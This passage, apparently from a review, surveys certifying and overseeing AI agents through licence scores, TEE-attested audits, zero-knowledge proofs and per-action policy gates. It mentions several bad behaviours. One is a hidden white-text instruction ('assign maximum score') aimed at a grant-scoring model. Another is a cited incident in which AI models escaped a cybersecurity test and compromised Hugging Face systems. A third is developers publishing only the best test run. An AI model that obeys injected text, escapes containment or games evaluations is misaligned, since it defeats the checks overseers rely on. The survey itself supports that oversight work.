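- the outcome and any conditions
- a hash of the audit package
- an expiry date and revocation status.

A deployment can be approved, approved with conditions, or denied. Conditions might include extra logging, a human veto or an earlier reassessment. The formula produces only approval or denial, and Saparning does not explain when a deployment that falls short should be approved with conditions instead of denied.

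The certificate has no field for the scores. In the previous section's example, the hospital read a model's score and applied its own threshold of 90. An ADAS gate would instead read a decision the authority had already made, which is simpler but leaves the hospital less room to apply its own standards. The certificate also has no separate field for the model's hash, so a gate would have to look in the audit package to confirm which model was running.

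### The rule with numbers in it

Suppose a European hospital wants an agent to sort emergency patients by urgency, and the policy requires at least 80 on every score. The paper gives no example scores, so the numbers below are invented.

| Score | As defined (interval) | With harm inverted (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 12 (8–17) | 88 (83–92) |
| Alignment | 91 (87–94) | 91 (87–94) |
| Externality | 15 (10–19) | 85 (81–90) |
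| Control | 88 (84–92) | 88 (84–92) |
| Auditability | 83 (78–88) | 83 (78–88) |
| **Lowest score** | **12** | **83** |
| **Lowest lower bound** | **8** | **78** |

Applied as written, the rule denies this agent because its risk score is only 12. But risk measures expected harm, so 12 is a good result. The rule would admit a far more dangerous agent that scored 90 for risk, 85 for externality and the same on the other three measures.

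In Saparning, a high score is evidently good, since a later passage has the authority suspend a deployment when its risk score falls below the threshold. This rule makes sense only if risk and externality are subtracted from 100, as in the right-hand column. The confidence interval must also be inverted. If expected harm could be as high as 17, the lower bound of the inverted score is 100 − 17 = 83.

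With that correction, the lowest score is 83 and the agent qualifies for ordinary use. But emergency triage is safety-critical, and the lower bound for auditability is 78, so the agent still does not qualify for triage. The five lower bounds average 82.6, which would be enough to pass if the rule used the average. Under the minimum rule, the hospital has to improve its record-keeping or gather enough evidence to narrow the interval. The authority might also approve the agent on condition that the hospital keeps more detailed logs.

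Determining the scores is a harder problem. Saparning calls for verifiable evidence and standardised tests, but does not name the tests or give a formula for any of the five scores. The externality score alone would have to combine discrimination, unemployment and geopolitical effects into a single number. Two authorities could examine the same evidence, weigh those effects differently and reach opposite decisions, each with a valid signature.

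The paper is a self-described blueprint and reports no trial or scores for real systems. Under Saparning's timetable, insurers would adopt ADAS in 2026 and 2027, and legislators would follow by 2029. ADAS is a design for using scores to decide which deployments are permitted, but nobody has yet shown that the scores would separate safe deployments from unsafe ones.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) avoids the problem of direction by modelling certification as a threshold on expected risk itself. It also recommends a separate standard for each task. The standard would be stricter for an agent that takes actions than for one that only processes information, and stricter still if the action is irreversible or could harm third parties.

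### The Trust Certificate

Tuan and Sanyal, whose June 2026 paper includes the Vietnamese bank, propose a licence for agents inside companies and specify the tests more fully. They begin with an operational envelope, a formal description of what the agent may do. Its five parts are shown here with the paper's example of an agent that looks for money laundering.

| Part | What it specifies | Example |
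|---|---|---|
| Permission boundary (Π) | Actions the agent may take | Flag a transaction, file a report or escalate, but not approve a loan |
| Domain scope (Σ) | Subjects it may reason about | Money laundering, customer identity and sanctions |
| Safety properties (Φ) | Rules that must hold every time | Never tell customers about a suspicious-activity report on them |
| Governance constraints (Γ) | Regulations that limit its decisions | US rules on financial crime |
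| Autonomy level (Λ) | How independently it acts, from L0 to L3 | L2: act within set limits and escalate when unsure |

The envelope and the tests both come from an ontology, a machine-readable description of an industry's roles, concepts and rules. For every regulation, a program generates at least one scenario in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should detect a violation. If the rule contains a number, such as the $10,000 above which US banks must report cash transactions, the program adds cases just below and just above it. Other scenarios test business calculations and whether the agent can be tricked into exceeding its authority. Another language model then judges whether each response passes.

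The Trust Certificate combines the envelope, the scenarios, the results, a verdict, the time and a signature. The signature covers the agent's code hash, model version and ontology version, and changing any of them makes the certificate invalid. The verdict depends on the share of scenarios the agent passes:

- **Approved**, at 95 percent or more: the gate allows deployment.
- **Conditional**, from 80 percent up to 95: an authorised person must review the agent first.
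- **Rejected**, below 80 percent: the gate blocks deployment.

A pass rate is poorly suited to safety properties that must hold every time. Under a 95 percent threshold, an agent that passes 191 of 200 scenarios (95.5 percent) earns approval even if all nine failures consist of telling customers about reports on them, which its envelope forbids absolutely. The minimum rule in ADAS exists to prevent this kind of trade-off. Tuan and Sanyal could adopt it by requiring a perfect record on safety properties and applying the 95 percent threshold to everything else.

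Tuan and Sanyal's experiment examined the method of generating tests. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write scenarios for five settings: financial technology, insurance and healthcare in the United States, and banking and insurance in Vietnam. Each time, they gave the model one of four kinds of information. Each combination of setting and information produced three sets of 30 scenarios, for a total of 1,800. They compared the scenarios with a checklist of 125 legal requirements and ran them against agents in which they had planted 25 faults. Claude Sonnet 4 also judged the results.

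| Information given to the model | Requirements covered | Planted faults caught | Industry specificity (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's role and industry only | 41% | 48% | 4.59 |
| Role and industry, with invented user types and scenario categories | 33% | 53% | 4.53 |
| Role and industry, with text extracts from the ontology | 45% | 57% | 4.62 |
| Role and industry, with the structured ontology | 48% | 40% | 4.77 |

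The structured ontology produced the most industry-specific tests and covered significantly more requirements than the invented user types, which Tuan and Sanyal treat as the main commercial alternative. It also covered more than the other two methods, but that lead could be chance. It caught the fewest planted faults, although the differences between methods were not significant. It again had an advantage over invented user types when Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 4 26B wrote the scenarios, by 14 and 11 percentage points respectively.

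These results do not yet support a licence. Tuan and Sanyal's design requires tests that cover at least 95 percent of the applicable regulations, about twice what the best method achieved against the checklist. No agent in the pilot reached the 95 percent pass rate for approval. Tuan and Sanyal describe both pass thresholds as illustrative because nobody has compared them with incident rates after deployment. The gate that would enforce the verdicts is still a proposed design. The study did not examine whether approved agents later behave better than rejected ones, which is what a hospital or bank would most want to know.

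The experiment also had little independence. One author designed both the ontology and the checklist, and Tuan founded the company that develops the platform. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge these limits and propose having outside experts check the checklist and repeating the judging with models from other companies.

### Certifying a single agent

A licence could instead cover only how independently an agent acts. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes an "autonomy certificate" that sets a maximum level from 1 to 5. At level 1 the user directs the work, at level 4 the user only approves important steps or resolves problems, and at level 5 the user can only watch the agent or switch it off. The developer submits the agent to an outside body with evidence that it stays within the claimed level, and the body runs its own tests. A new tool or working environment can invalidate the certificate,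 in which case the developer has to apply again. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) also treats certificates as professional licences for agents, but notes that there is still no formal protocol for issuing, renewing or withdrawing them.

In January 2025, a year before ADAS, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) made a more cautious proposal to certify agent instances. An instance is an agent as it runs for one particular user, with its own memory, history and tools. Two instances of the same model may deserve different treatment, for example if one can only search the web and the other can spend money from a company account.

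Their examples of what a certificate could cover are fairly modest: which tools the instance can use, how capable it is, how much autonomy it has been authorised to exercise and how it handles sensitive information. Capability could matter because a strong agent might more easily manipulate a weak one with instructions hidden in a message. A user might therefore want their agent to deal only with agents no more capable than itself. Confirming an instance's capabilities after its owner has modified it would probably mean studying records of its behaviour, and Chan and colleagues consider doing this without invading privacy an open problem.

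Chan and colleagues see some of the same benefits as Saparning. If people and agents could choose to deal only with certified agents, developers would have a reason to build the certified safeguards. Demand would probably be strongest in government and in regulated fields such as healthcare. They also use the HTTPS comparison, but in their version the system warns others about agents that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers flag unencrypted sites. Whoever receives a warning still decides what to do, so a mistaken certificate does less damage than it would if it served as an automatic licence.

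Chan and colleagues want certificates to contain only claims that current science can support. They doubt that anyone can put a useful bound on the chance that an agent will ever break a safety rule, and warn that certifying such claims could create a false sense of security. Their standard would rule out much of what an authority would score under ADAS, at least until better methods exist.

They leave open who should make each kind of claim, how others could verify it, and how a relying party could tell that a certificate belongs to the instance it is dealing with. They ask when an issuer should withdraw a certificate, because claims about future behaviour may become outdated the longer an agent runs. They also ask who should oversee the issuers and what recourse people should have if a certificate is wrong.

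A relying party can sometimes avoid these questions by checking the work directly. For instance, a company that receives code from an unfamiliar agent can run software to verify that the code is correct, whether or not anyone has certified the agent.

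## The case for certifying only what ran and what was tested

Cryptography can prove which model ran, which policy its operator had loaded and what score the model got on a fixed set of questions. Some researchers think a certificate should record only those facts, without a safety verdict, and that the relying party should decide what the facts justify.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* applies the idea to an agency that uses AI to help score grant applications. Each application gets a signed record of the model, scoring rubric, input and output. An auditor can use the record to confirm that the approved model processed the application and that nobody changed the score afterwards, but can't use it to confirm that the score was fair. An applicant could hide the words "assign maximum score" in white text. If the approved model followed that instruction,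 every signature would still be valid. The paper's design therefore removes invisible text before scoring, logs anything suspicious and leaves the funding decision to a human panel.

In practice, the narrower view is mostly a rule about wording. An issuer could certify that a model with a given hash was given 500 prompts from a named test and produced 12 answers that a named classifier labelled toxic, but it could not certify that "this model is safe for customer service". The certificate has to name the classifier because "toxic" here means only what that classifier labels as toxic.

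A bare score is harder to use than the approvals Saparning proposes. A small clinic may not know whether 12 in 500 is good enough. It could pay a specialist for signed advice, but it could then tell the measurement apart from one specialist's opinion.

### Attestable Audits step by step

Attestable Audits, the Cambridge system behind the toxicity score in the first section, is a detailed design for such certificates. Schnabl and colleagues assume that the model's provider will not share its weights, that the auditor will show the test only to a regulator, and that everything runs on a third party's computers.

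The auditor and the regulator first agree on the test code and questions. Each later stage begins in the same way. A TEE starts from a published software image, generates a new pair of keys and signs an attestation of its measurement and public key. The provider and the auditor check this attestation before they encrypt anything for the TEE. The stages are:

1. **Preparation (optional).** The provider sends the full model, *M*. The TEE quantises it, which means storing each weight in fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. It returns the compressed model, *M*q, to the provider and publishes an attestation containing the hashes of both.
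2. **Audit.** The provider sends *M*q to a new TEE, and the auditor sends the test code and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a sealed-off area where neither party's code can interfere with the measurements. It publishes one overall result, *R*, with an attestation in a transparency log, and shuts down.
3. **Use.** Another TEE downloads the earlier attestations from the log. The provider loads a model, and the TEE shuts down if the hash does not match. When a user sends a prompt, *p*, the TEE returns an answer, *x*, with a new attestation.

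| Attestation | What it binds | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | The software's measurement and the new public key | Only this software can read data encrypted with this key |
| Preparation | Hash(*M*) and Hash(*M*q) | The compressed model came from this full model |
| Audit | Hash(*M*q), the hash of the test code and questions, and *R* | This model got this result on this test |
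| Answer | Hash of the running model, *p*, *x* and *R* | The model that gave this answer has this result |

The pseudocode for the audit leaves *R* out of the signed data, although the main text includes it. If a developer followed the pseudocode, the signature would cover the model and the test but not the score, so anyone could attach a different score without invalidating the signature.

The answer attestation makes the certificate useful after the audit. A user who receives a harmful answer can keep the attestation and use it to show a regulator that an audited model produced the answer. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use an attestation in court to prove that the model driving at the time of an accident was the audited one.

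### What the prototype cost

Besides the toxicity test, Schnabl and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 500 prompts from a news-summary test. They compressed the model to 4 bits per weight for the TEE and for two runs on ordinary processors, and ran a 16-bit version on a GPU for comparison.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Toxic answers |
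|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, TEE, 4 cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| 4-bit, no TEE, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| 4-bit, no TEE, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| 16-bit, no TEE, GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The TEE cost $5.80, about 48 times as much as the GPU at $0.12. The paper's introduction and conclusion put the prototype's cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure compares the GPU with an ordinary processor, which cost $2.61. It leaves out the TEE, which multiplies the cost by a further 2.2.

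Most of the expense came from running the model without a GPU. With the same number of cores, the TEE slowed the model by only about 10 percent, but it doubled the price because Schnabl and colleagues had to rent an eight-core machine to give the TEE four cores.

Newer hardware removes much of this overhead. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on the same server with its TEE protections on and off. With well-configured software, the protections reduced output by about 1 to 3 percent. A 229-billion-parameter model spread over four GPUs lost about 1.5 percent. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues had listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limit on the size of model a TEE could test.

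Standard software did much worse, losing 30 to 40 percent. Each instruction to the GPU passes through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 millionths of a second, and producing one token can take nearly 200 instructions. Sending them as a single bundle removes most of the delay. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, measured speed, not whether the protections would stop an attacker. Even so, the slowdown is now a much weaker reason not to run a test inside a TEE.

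### When the tested model is not the one in use

The preparation stage lets a provider sell the full model while presenting the compressed model's score as an approximation of the full model's score. The attestation proves that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that they behave alike. On MMLU, the compressed model in the TEE scored 51.4 percent and the 16-bit model scored 58.9 percent.

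Compression may not account for the whole gap. The two runs used different context sizes (the amount of text a model can read at once). With 500 questions, chance alone can also move a score by about four points either way. In a separate comparison that used matching settings and counted only readable answers, a 4-bit version scored 56.2 percent and an 8-bit version 57.5 percent. A 2-bit version did worse, mainly because it more often failed to answer in the required format.

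Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the preparation stage could also cover fine-tuning (further training on new examples). The difference could then be much larger, since developers fine-tune a model to change its behaviour. A strict certificate would attach a score only to the hash of the model that was tested. A separate attestation would state where another model came from, and the relying party would have to judge how much of the score carried over.

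Scores also vary when the model stays the same. Across the three runs of the 4-bit model, the toxicity rate ranged from 1.7 to 2.4 percent, partly because of randomness in text generation. If a gate allowed at most 2 percent, the same model could pass or fail by chance.

A developer could repeat a test and publish only the best run. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that one leading AI company tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the top scorer. A valid signature on that result would not have revealed the other 26 versions. Requiring developers to log every test before it starts would make discarded runs easier to spot.

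### Secret questions for a secret model

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which neither side had to reveal its secrets. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare the problem of leaked test data to a student seeing exam questions in advance, which can produce a meaningless perfect score. According to Trask and colleagues, an earlier study found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined.

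The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running in a TEE with an Nvidia H100 GPU on Google's cloud. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested it with prompts from a reserve held by the industry group MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a test with its own prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an earlier trial, in 2024, that used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

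Each side also had code that it did not want to show the other, but hidden code might copy the secrets and send them out. The system therefore lets each side black out parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data outside the TEE. Once both sides approve the visible code, the TEE runs the test and releases the result.

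The test did not fully meet this standard. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering work, so some of it could be neither inspected nor checked against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, so the evaluators had to trust Google to confirm that the protections were in place for a test of a Google model on Google's cloud.

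Trask and colleagues describe the procedure but do not give the model's scores. They describe no equivalent of the Cambridge answer attestation, so customers who use Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite cannot check that they are getting the version the evaluators tested. They found that legal agreements and code review were now bigger obstacles than computing costs. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation plans to work on similar methods with OpenMined, the nonprofit that developed the software, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

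### Trust in the hardware maker

With a TEE, a relying party has to trust fewer parties, but it still has to trust the hardware maker. Trask and colleagues explain that a cloud company would normally need the chip maker's help to fake a report. In the Cambridge prototype, Amazon filled both roles, so this separation did not exist.

A measurement is also of little use to someone who does not know what software it represents. Trask and colleagues recommend software that anyone can rebuild from its public source code to get the same hash. Otherwise, users can tell that the TEE is running some fixed program but not which one. Their own test also did not meet this recommendation, because outsiders could not reproduce each build of the operating system. The chip's lowest-level software is usually closed, so users still have to trust the maker for that part.

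The report's signature depends on secret numbers that the maker puts into each chip. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from current processors. Someone with a stolen key could sign a convincing report for a test that never took place in a TEE. Relying parties therefore have to trust the maker to protect the keys and to cancel a stolen one before anyone misuses it.

A report can mislead even when the key is safe. The security company Trail of Bits found a flaw in WhatsApp's private AI service that could have exposed users' messages while the report still passed as valid (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). Meta has since fixed the flaw.

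Physical access is a particular concern for safety tests. Nvidia's documentation excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats the H100 protects against, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. A customer who rents a TEE mainly worries about an outsider or a dishonest cloud company. But an AI developer that runs a safety test on its own machines has physical access to them and also benefits from a good score.

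Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several makers, so that each relying party can choose which to trust. This makes a false result harder to pass off, but it puts the secret model and questions at greater risk, since an attacker can read them by breaking any one of the TEEs.

### TRACE and records of agents at work

*Attestable Audits* covers a model that answers prompts. OPAQUE's TRACE format records what an agent ran and did while using tools. The format combines existing standards, as the sample record in *TRACE v0.1* shows.

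| Part of the record | In the sample | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Signed envelope | The whole record | Entity Attestation Token (EAT) |
| Agent's identity | A payments agent | SPIFFE, a naming scheme for programs |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a hash of its weights | SPDX or CycloneDX, formats for lists of components |
| Software build | Level 2 and a hash | SLSA, a scale for how securely developers build software |
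| Tool calls | A hash covering three calls | MCP and Agent2Agent, protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another |
| Verifier's verdict | "Affirming" | EAR, the verdict format described earlier |
| Log entry | A link | SCITT, the IETF design for transparency logs |

Other fields in the record give a hash of the policy, show that the software was set to enforce it, and label the data "confidential". A relying party can check the record without contacting its issuer.

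These fields show less than they might seem to. The policy's hash identifies the rules in force but does not show whether they were sensible. The hash of the tool calls is useful only to someone who also has the full list of calls. Anthropic would have to supply the hash of Claude's weights because it does not release the weights.

OPAQUE's Imran Siddique leads the work on TRACE under the Linux Foundation's governance. OPAQUE (2026) argues that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls remained in force. It cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a cybersecurity test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, takes a position close to the narrower view. He says people may be unable to predict how future models will reason, but they can limit what the models are allowed to do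 and "prove what they actually did".

Adoption is hard to judge. Infosecurity Magazine reports that developers downloaded TRACE's software library nearly 135,000 times in its first ten weeks, but downloads do not show how many organisations act on the records. The maintainers released version 0.1 as a developer preview and warned that the format might change.

TRACE has no field for a test score, but a gate could combine a TRACE record with an audit attestation. If both contained the same hash of the model's weights, the two would show which model an agent used and how that model had scored.

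### Zero-knowledge proofs of test results

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the hardware maker from the list of trusted parties. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes how this would work for a model's result on a set of test texts. The developer publishes a commitment, *c*, which fixes the weights without revealing them, much as a hash does. The developer then proves that it knows secret weights θ for which

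Commit(θ) = *c* and Score(θ, *S*) = *v*

where *S* is the set of test texts and *v* is the claimed result. The auditor can check the proof without repeating the test.

The auditor still has to choose a good test, and somebody has to check that the proof software is sound. In this design the test texts are public, so a developer could train a model on them before the test. A TEE can keep the questions secret, as in the Gemini test.

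It also matters which part of the calculation a proof covers. *Theory Under Construction* (2026) describes a tool that proves a benchmark score was calculated correctly without revealing the model's answers. Proving the scoring is much easier than proving that a particular large model wrote those answers, and a full certificate would need both proofs.

Proofs of the second kind used to be extremely slow. *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a researcher's summary of a talk, reports that proving usually takes more than 1,000 times the resources of running the model. It also reports that the time to prove one token from GPT-2, a small 2019 model, fell from 3,600 seconds to 1.5 in three years. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved a GPT-2 computation in under 25 seconds. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reached 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for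 Gemma 3, a more recent Google model. Checking a proof took at most 3.7 seconds.

Full proofs were still slow for larger models in early 2026. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) put the time at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, and propose a faster check based on sampling. In April, the paper on grant applications described full proofs as impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters.

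Four months later, the start-up Attestable announced proofs for Gemma 4 31B at 53 tokens a second on a single H100. CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI* reports that three mathematicians founded the company in 2025.

The table below shows how long each method would take for a test with 500 answers of 100 tokens each. The times are rough because the models and hardware differ.

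| Method | Model | Speed | Time for 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU without proof (2025) | Llama-3.1-8B | 202 tokens a second | 4 minutes |
| TEE without a GPU (2025) | Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit | 1.84 tokens a second | 7.5 hours |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 | 174 tokens a minute | 4.8 hours |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens a minute | 9.7 hours |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4 31B | 53 tokens a second | 16 minutes |

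A developer runs a test once, but its model may answer millions of prompts afterwards. Waiting ten hours to prove a test score could be acceptable, while a customer would not wait over a minute for proof of each 100-token answer. DeepProve can split the work across several machines to reach as much as 1,855 tokens a minute, though the developer has to pay for the extra machines.

According to noze, Attestable's system handles at most 16,000 tokens at a time, a sixteenth of what Gemma 4 31B normally accepts. It also rounds some of the model's calculations to 8-bit integers, so the proof covers a slightly altered version of the model. As with the compressed model in the Cambridge prototype, someone would have to test whether the altered version behaves like the original.

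As of 12 August, Attestable had not named its proof system or published an analysis of its security. This omission matters more for a proof than for most products, because a proof's main benefit is that nobody has to take the company's word for the result. Until outsiders can examine the system, a relying party would have to trust Attestable instead of a chip maker.

### Tests that the public can replay

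Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, wants the public to be able to repeat a developer's safety tests. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, notes that outsiders cannot currently confirm that the model in a safety report is the one they are using, or that the published transcript is complete. Tang proposes three steps:

1. The developer includes a hash in the name of every version of a model that it releases.
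2. A TEE records the safety tests, including the full transcripts and hashes of the inputs.
3. The developer places an identical copy of the model in escrow and commits in advance to a schedule for making it public. One possible trigger is the point at which public models already exceed it on every risk that the developer tracks.

Once the model is public, anyone can compare its hash with the published one and run the tests again. The results will match only if the model gives the same answer to the same prompt every time. Model output is often partly random, as the varying scores in the Cambridge prototype illustrate, so Tang's plan depends on software that removes this variation.

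The plan would give developers a reason to be honest, since people would eventually discover a false transcript, but that might happen only after customers had used the model for years. Tang suggests that, before anyone releases the model's weights, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the model in escrow produced particular answers.

Tang does not say who would hold the copy in escrow. The job would carry some risk, because thieves would have a strong reason to steal a collection of unreleased models. The holder would also need the power to publish on schedule even if a developer changed its mind.

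## The case for authorising each action instead of the model

Since nobody can certify how a model will behave everywhere, some researchers want software to check each consequential action when an agent proposes it. To move money, for example, an agent would send a request to an access gate, which would compare the request with a written policy. The same policy would apply whichever model made the request. The gate would check every request, unlike a licence that approves a whole deployment once.

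The gate can also pass a request to a person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this for actions that are lawful but have serious consequences. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a company's accounts but still need a person's approval before it places an order.

### Evidence at the point of action

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) starts from how institutions treat professionals whose reasoning they cannot inspect. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug in the United States needs a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). A different authority vouches for each, and none examines how the doctor reached the decision.

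Salfeld-Nebgen wants the same arrangement for agents. The agent plans however it likes, but it has no credentials for high-risk actions and works as a courier:

1. The agent tells the gate what it wants to do. The gate returns a random identifier for the request and a list of the evidence it requires.
2. The agent collects the evidence from independent services. Each service checks one condition and signs a statement containing its finding, the identifier and an expiry time.
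3. The agent delivers the statements. The gate checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, confirms that nothing is missing and applies the policy. It refuses unless the policy permits the action.
4. The gate carries out the action itself or gives the agent a narrow, signed permission to do so. It records the decision and the evidence in a tamper-evident log.

The agent cannot forge the evidence because it does not hold the services' keys, and the identifier serves as a nonce.

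| Action | Service | What the service must confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy software | Build system | The tests passed and cover at least 80% of the code |
| | Code review system | At least two people approved, and no comments are unresolved |
| | Security scanner | There are no critical or high-severity flaws |
| Prescribe a drug | Patient records | The patient is at least 18 |
| | Drug-interaction service | The drug is safe to combine with the patient's others |
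| | DEA register | The licence is valid and covers this class of drug |

The certificates in this scheme describe the build or the patient, and the agent does not have to prove which model it runs, how it reasoned or how it scored on any test.

The statements still have to describe the right build or patient. The build system's sample statement lists passing tests with 94.2 percent coverage but no hash of the software, so the build system has to check that its results are for the version the agent intends to deploy. Salfeld-Nebgen has published a working demonstration but no measurements of its performance.

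### The Sovereign Assurance Boundary

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, apply a similar idea to computing infrastructure and measure a prototype. Suppose an agent trying to end a network outage asks to open a port in a firewall. The request goes through six steps:

1. A compiler turns the request into a contract, a structured record of the exact change, the system it affects and how to undo it.
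2. A collector gathers evidence, such as network measurements and the incident ticket, and hashes it.
3. A scorer estimates how much harm the change could do.
4. A policy engine checks the contract against the institution's rules and uses the score to decide what further approval it needs.
5. Once the approvals arrive, a component called the airlock signs a certificate. The certificate covers the contract, the evidence hash, the approvals and the policy version, and is valid only for a limited time.
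6. A broker, which alone holds the credentials to change the infrastructure, verifies the certificate. It also checks for revocation and confirms that the firewall has not changed significantly since the approval. Only then does it use the credentials.

The score for a contract C is a weighted sum:

R(C) = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU

B is the number of systems the change could affect, P the extra privileges it needs, D the sensitivity of the data, I the difficulty of reversing it and U the uncertainty in the evidence. Security engineers set the weights by replaying past incidents. Restarting a simple service needs only a policy check. Rolling back a deployment also needs approval from a panel of automated validators. Changing a firewall needs both of these and human signatures, and no agent may delete audit logs.

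Unlike Saparning's minimum rule, a weighted sum can hide one serious risk when the other four are small. To reduce this problem, He and Yu let the policy require stricter approval for a whole class of actions, regardless of each action's score.

To test the prototype, three engineers labelled 500 contracts with the correct decision, the approval route and whether the action was safe. He and Yu ran the full set five times, for 2,500 admission attempts.

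| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median time for a policy check alone | 1.84 ms |
| Median time with three validators | 185 ms |
| Median time for the broker to verify a certificate | 0.15 ms |
| Time for a revocation to reach the brokers (95th percentile) | 12.4 ms |
| Agreement with the engineers on the approval route | 96.8% |
| Unsafe admissions | 0.4% |
| Reduction in human approvals, compared with reviewing everything | 68.2% |

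The timings come from one workstation with simulated changes, so a real network would be slower. The unsafe admissions matter more than the timings. If the rate applies to all attempts, the prototype let through about ten unsafe actions. At that rate, a company whose agents proposed 10,000 similar changes a day would admit about 40 unsafe ones. Revocation would help only with certificates that the broker had not yet used.

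### Four checks before a tool call

Agents can acquire new tools after someone has approved them. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, gives the example of an agent that its owner certified to write and test code. The agent then installs a web browser from a plugin marketplace, and its ordinary login credentials remain valid. Zhou's certificate therefore includes a hash of the agent's full list of tools. When the agent asks to use a credential, such as a database password, a verifier makes four checks:

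1. **Chain of issuers.** The certificate must lead back through valid signatures to an issuer the verifier trusts. Nobody in the chain may pass on more authority than they hold.
2. **Match of tools.** The verifier hashes the agent's current list of tools and compares the result with the certificate.
3. **Trust limits.** Credentials fall into four tiers, from T0, which only people may use, to T3, the least sensitive. The agent's certificate sets the most sensitive tier it may reach.
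4. **Revocation.** The issuer must not have withdrawn the certificate.

The verifier refuses access if any check fails. Implementers of the third check have to rank the tiers by sensitivity, because simply comparing their numbers would let a T2 agent use a T0 credential.

The checks and log entry add about 0.62 milliseconds to a tool call that typically takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. Zhou also tested the wider system on a team of five agents that made real calls to Claude. The system detected all seven staged attacks and raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs. In one attack, the agent had a valid certificate and the right model name but returned text the attacker had written. Zhou caught this only by running the declared model again and comparing the outputs.

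The four checks establish what an agent is allowed to use, but they do not cover what it is about to do. A certified payment agent would pass whether it was paying a supplier or a thief. Tools that run arbitrary code are a particular problem because the hash shows that the agent can run code, but not which code it will run. For a closed-source tool, the hash covers only the public description, so a vendor could change the program without changing the hash. A gate would need a separate policy for each action.

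### Attested actions in KNOX

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) puts that policy and the software that enforces it inside a TEE. It is designed for regulatory sandboxes, where the EU's AI Act lets companies test systems under supervision before selling them.

A planning model reads the user's request before the agent sees any outside material. It writes a manifest listing the expected tool calls in order, the permitted operating-system calls, the applicable laws and the conditions for stopping. A monitor compares each tool call with the manifest and blocks any that do not match. The monitor adds every decision to a chain of hashes, and the TEE signs the final hash together with a summary of the record's structure. Several regulators can check the complete record without seeing the model's weights.

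The comparison with the planned tool calls worked perfectly in the tests, as expected from a comparison of hashes. Forbidden operating-system calls were harder to stop, because a tool can make them internally, where the monitor cannot detect them. The monitor alone stopped 74 percent, and operating-system restrictions stopped the rest. The TEE's signed report does not directly prove that those restrictions were in place.

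Legal compliance requires judgement. A hospital agent may send a patient's test results to an insurer for payment, but sending them to a marketing company could break US privacy law. KNOX uses a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to make this decision. Duddu and colleagues tested it on agents built from three other models. It blocked every unlawful disclosure by two of the agents but only 81.8 percent of those by the third, which ran Gemma-3-12B. It allowed 90 to 96 percent of lawful disclosures.

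KNOX added less than 1 percent to the running time, but the tools in the experiment returned placeholder responses, so the results do not show how much useful work an agent could finish under these rules. The rules would also block an agent that changed its plan for a good reason. Duddu and colleagues accept this in a sandbox, where regulators can use the share of blocked actions to decide whether a system is ready for release.

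### When one action reveals the harm

Payments suit this approach because the gate can read the recipient and the amount in the request. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 attacks that people had written for a public contest to trick a simulated bank's agent into sending money. Fourteen models played the agent, with and without a gate that checked each payment against a fixed policy.

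At the three levels where the policy allowed some recipients and forbade others, the models made 140 forbidden payments in 76,842 runs without the gate and none in 69,297 runs with it. With the gate, 25,370 permitted payments went through. Uchibeke works for the company that develops the gate, but has released the data and scoring code.

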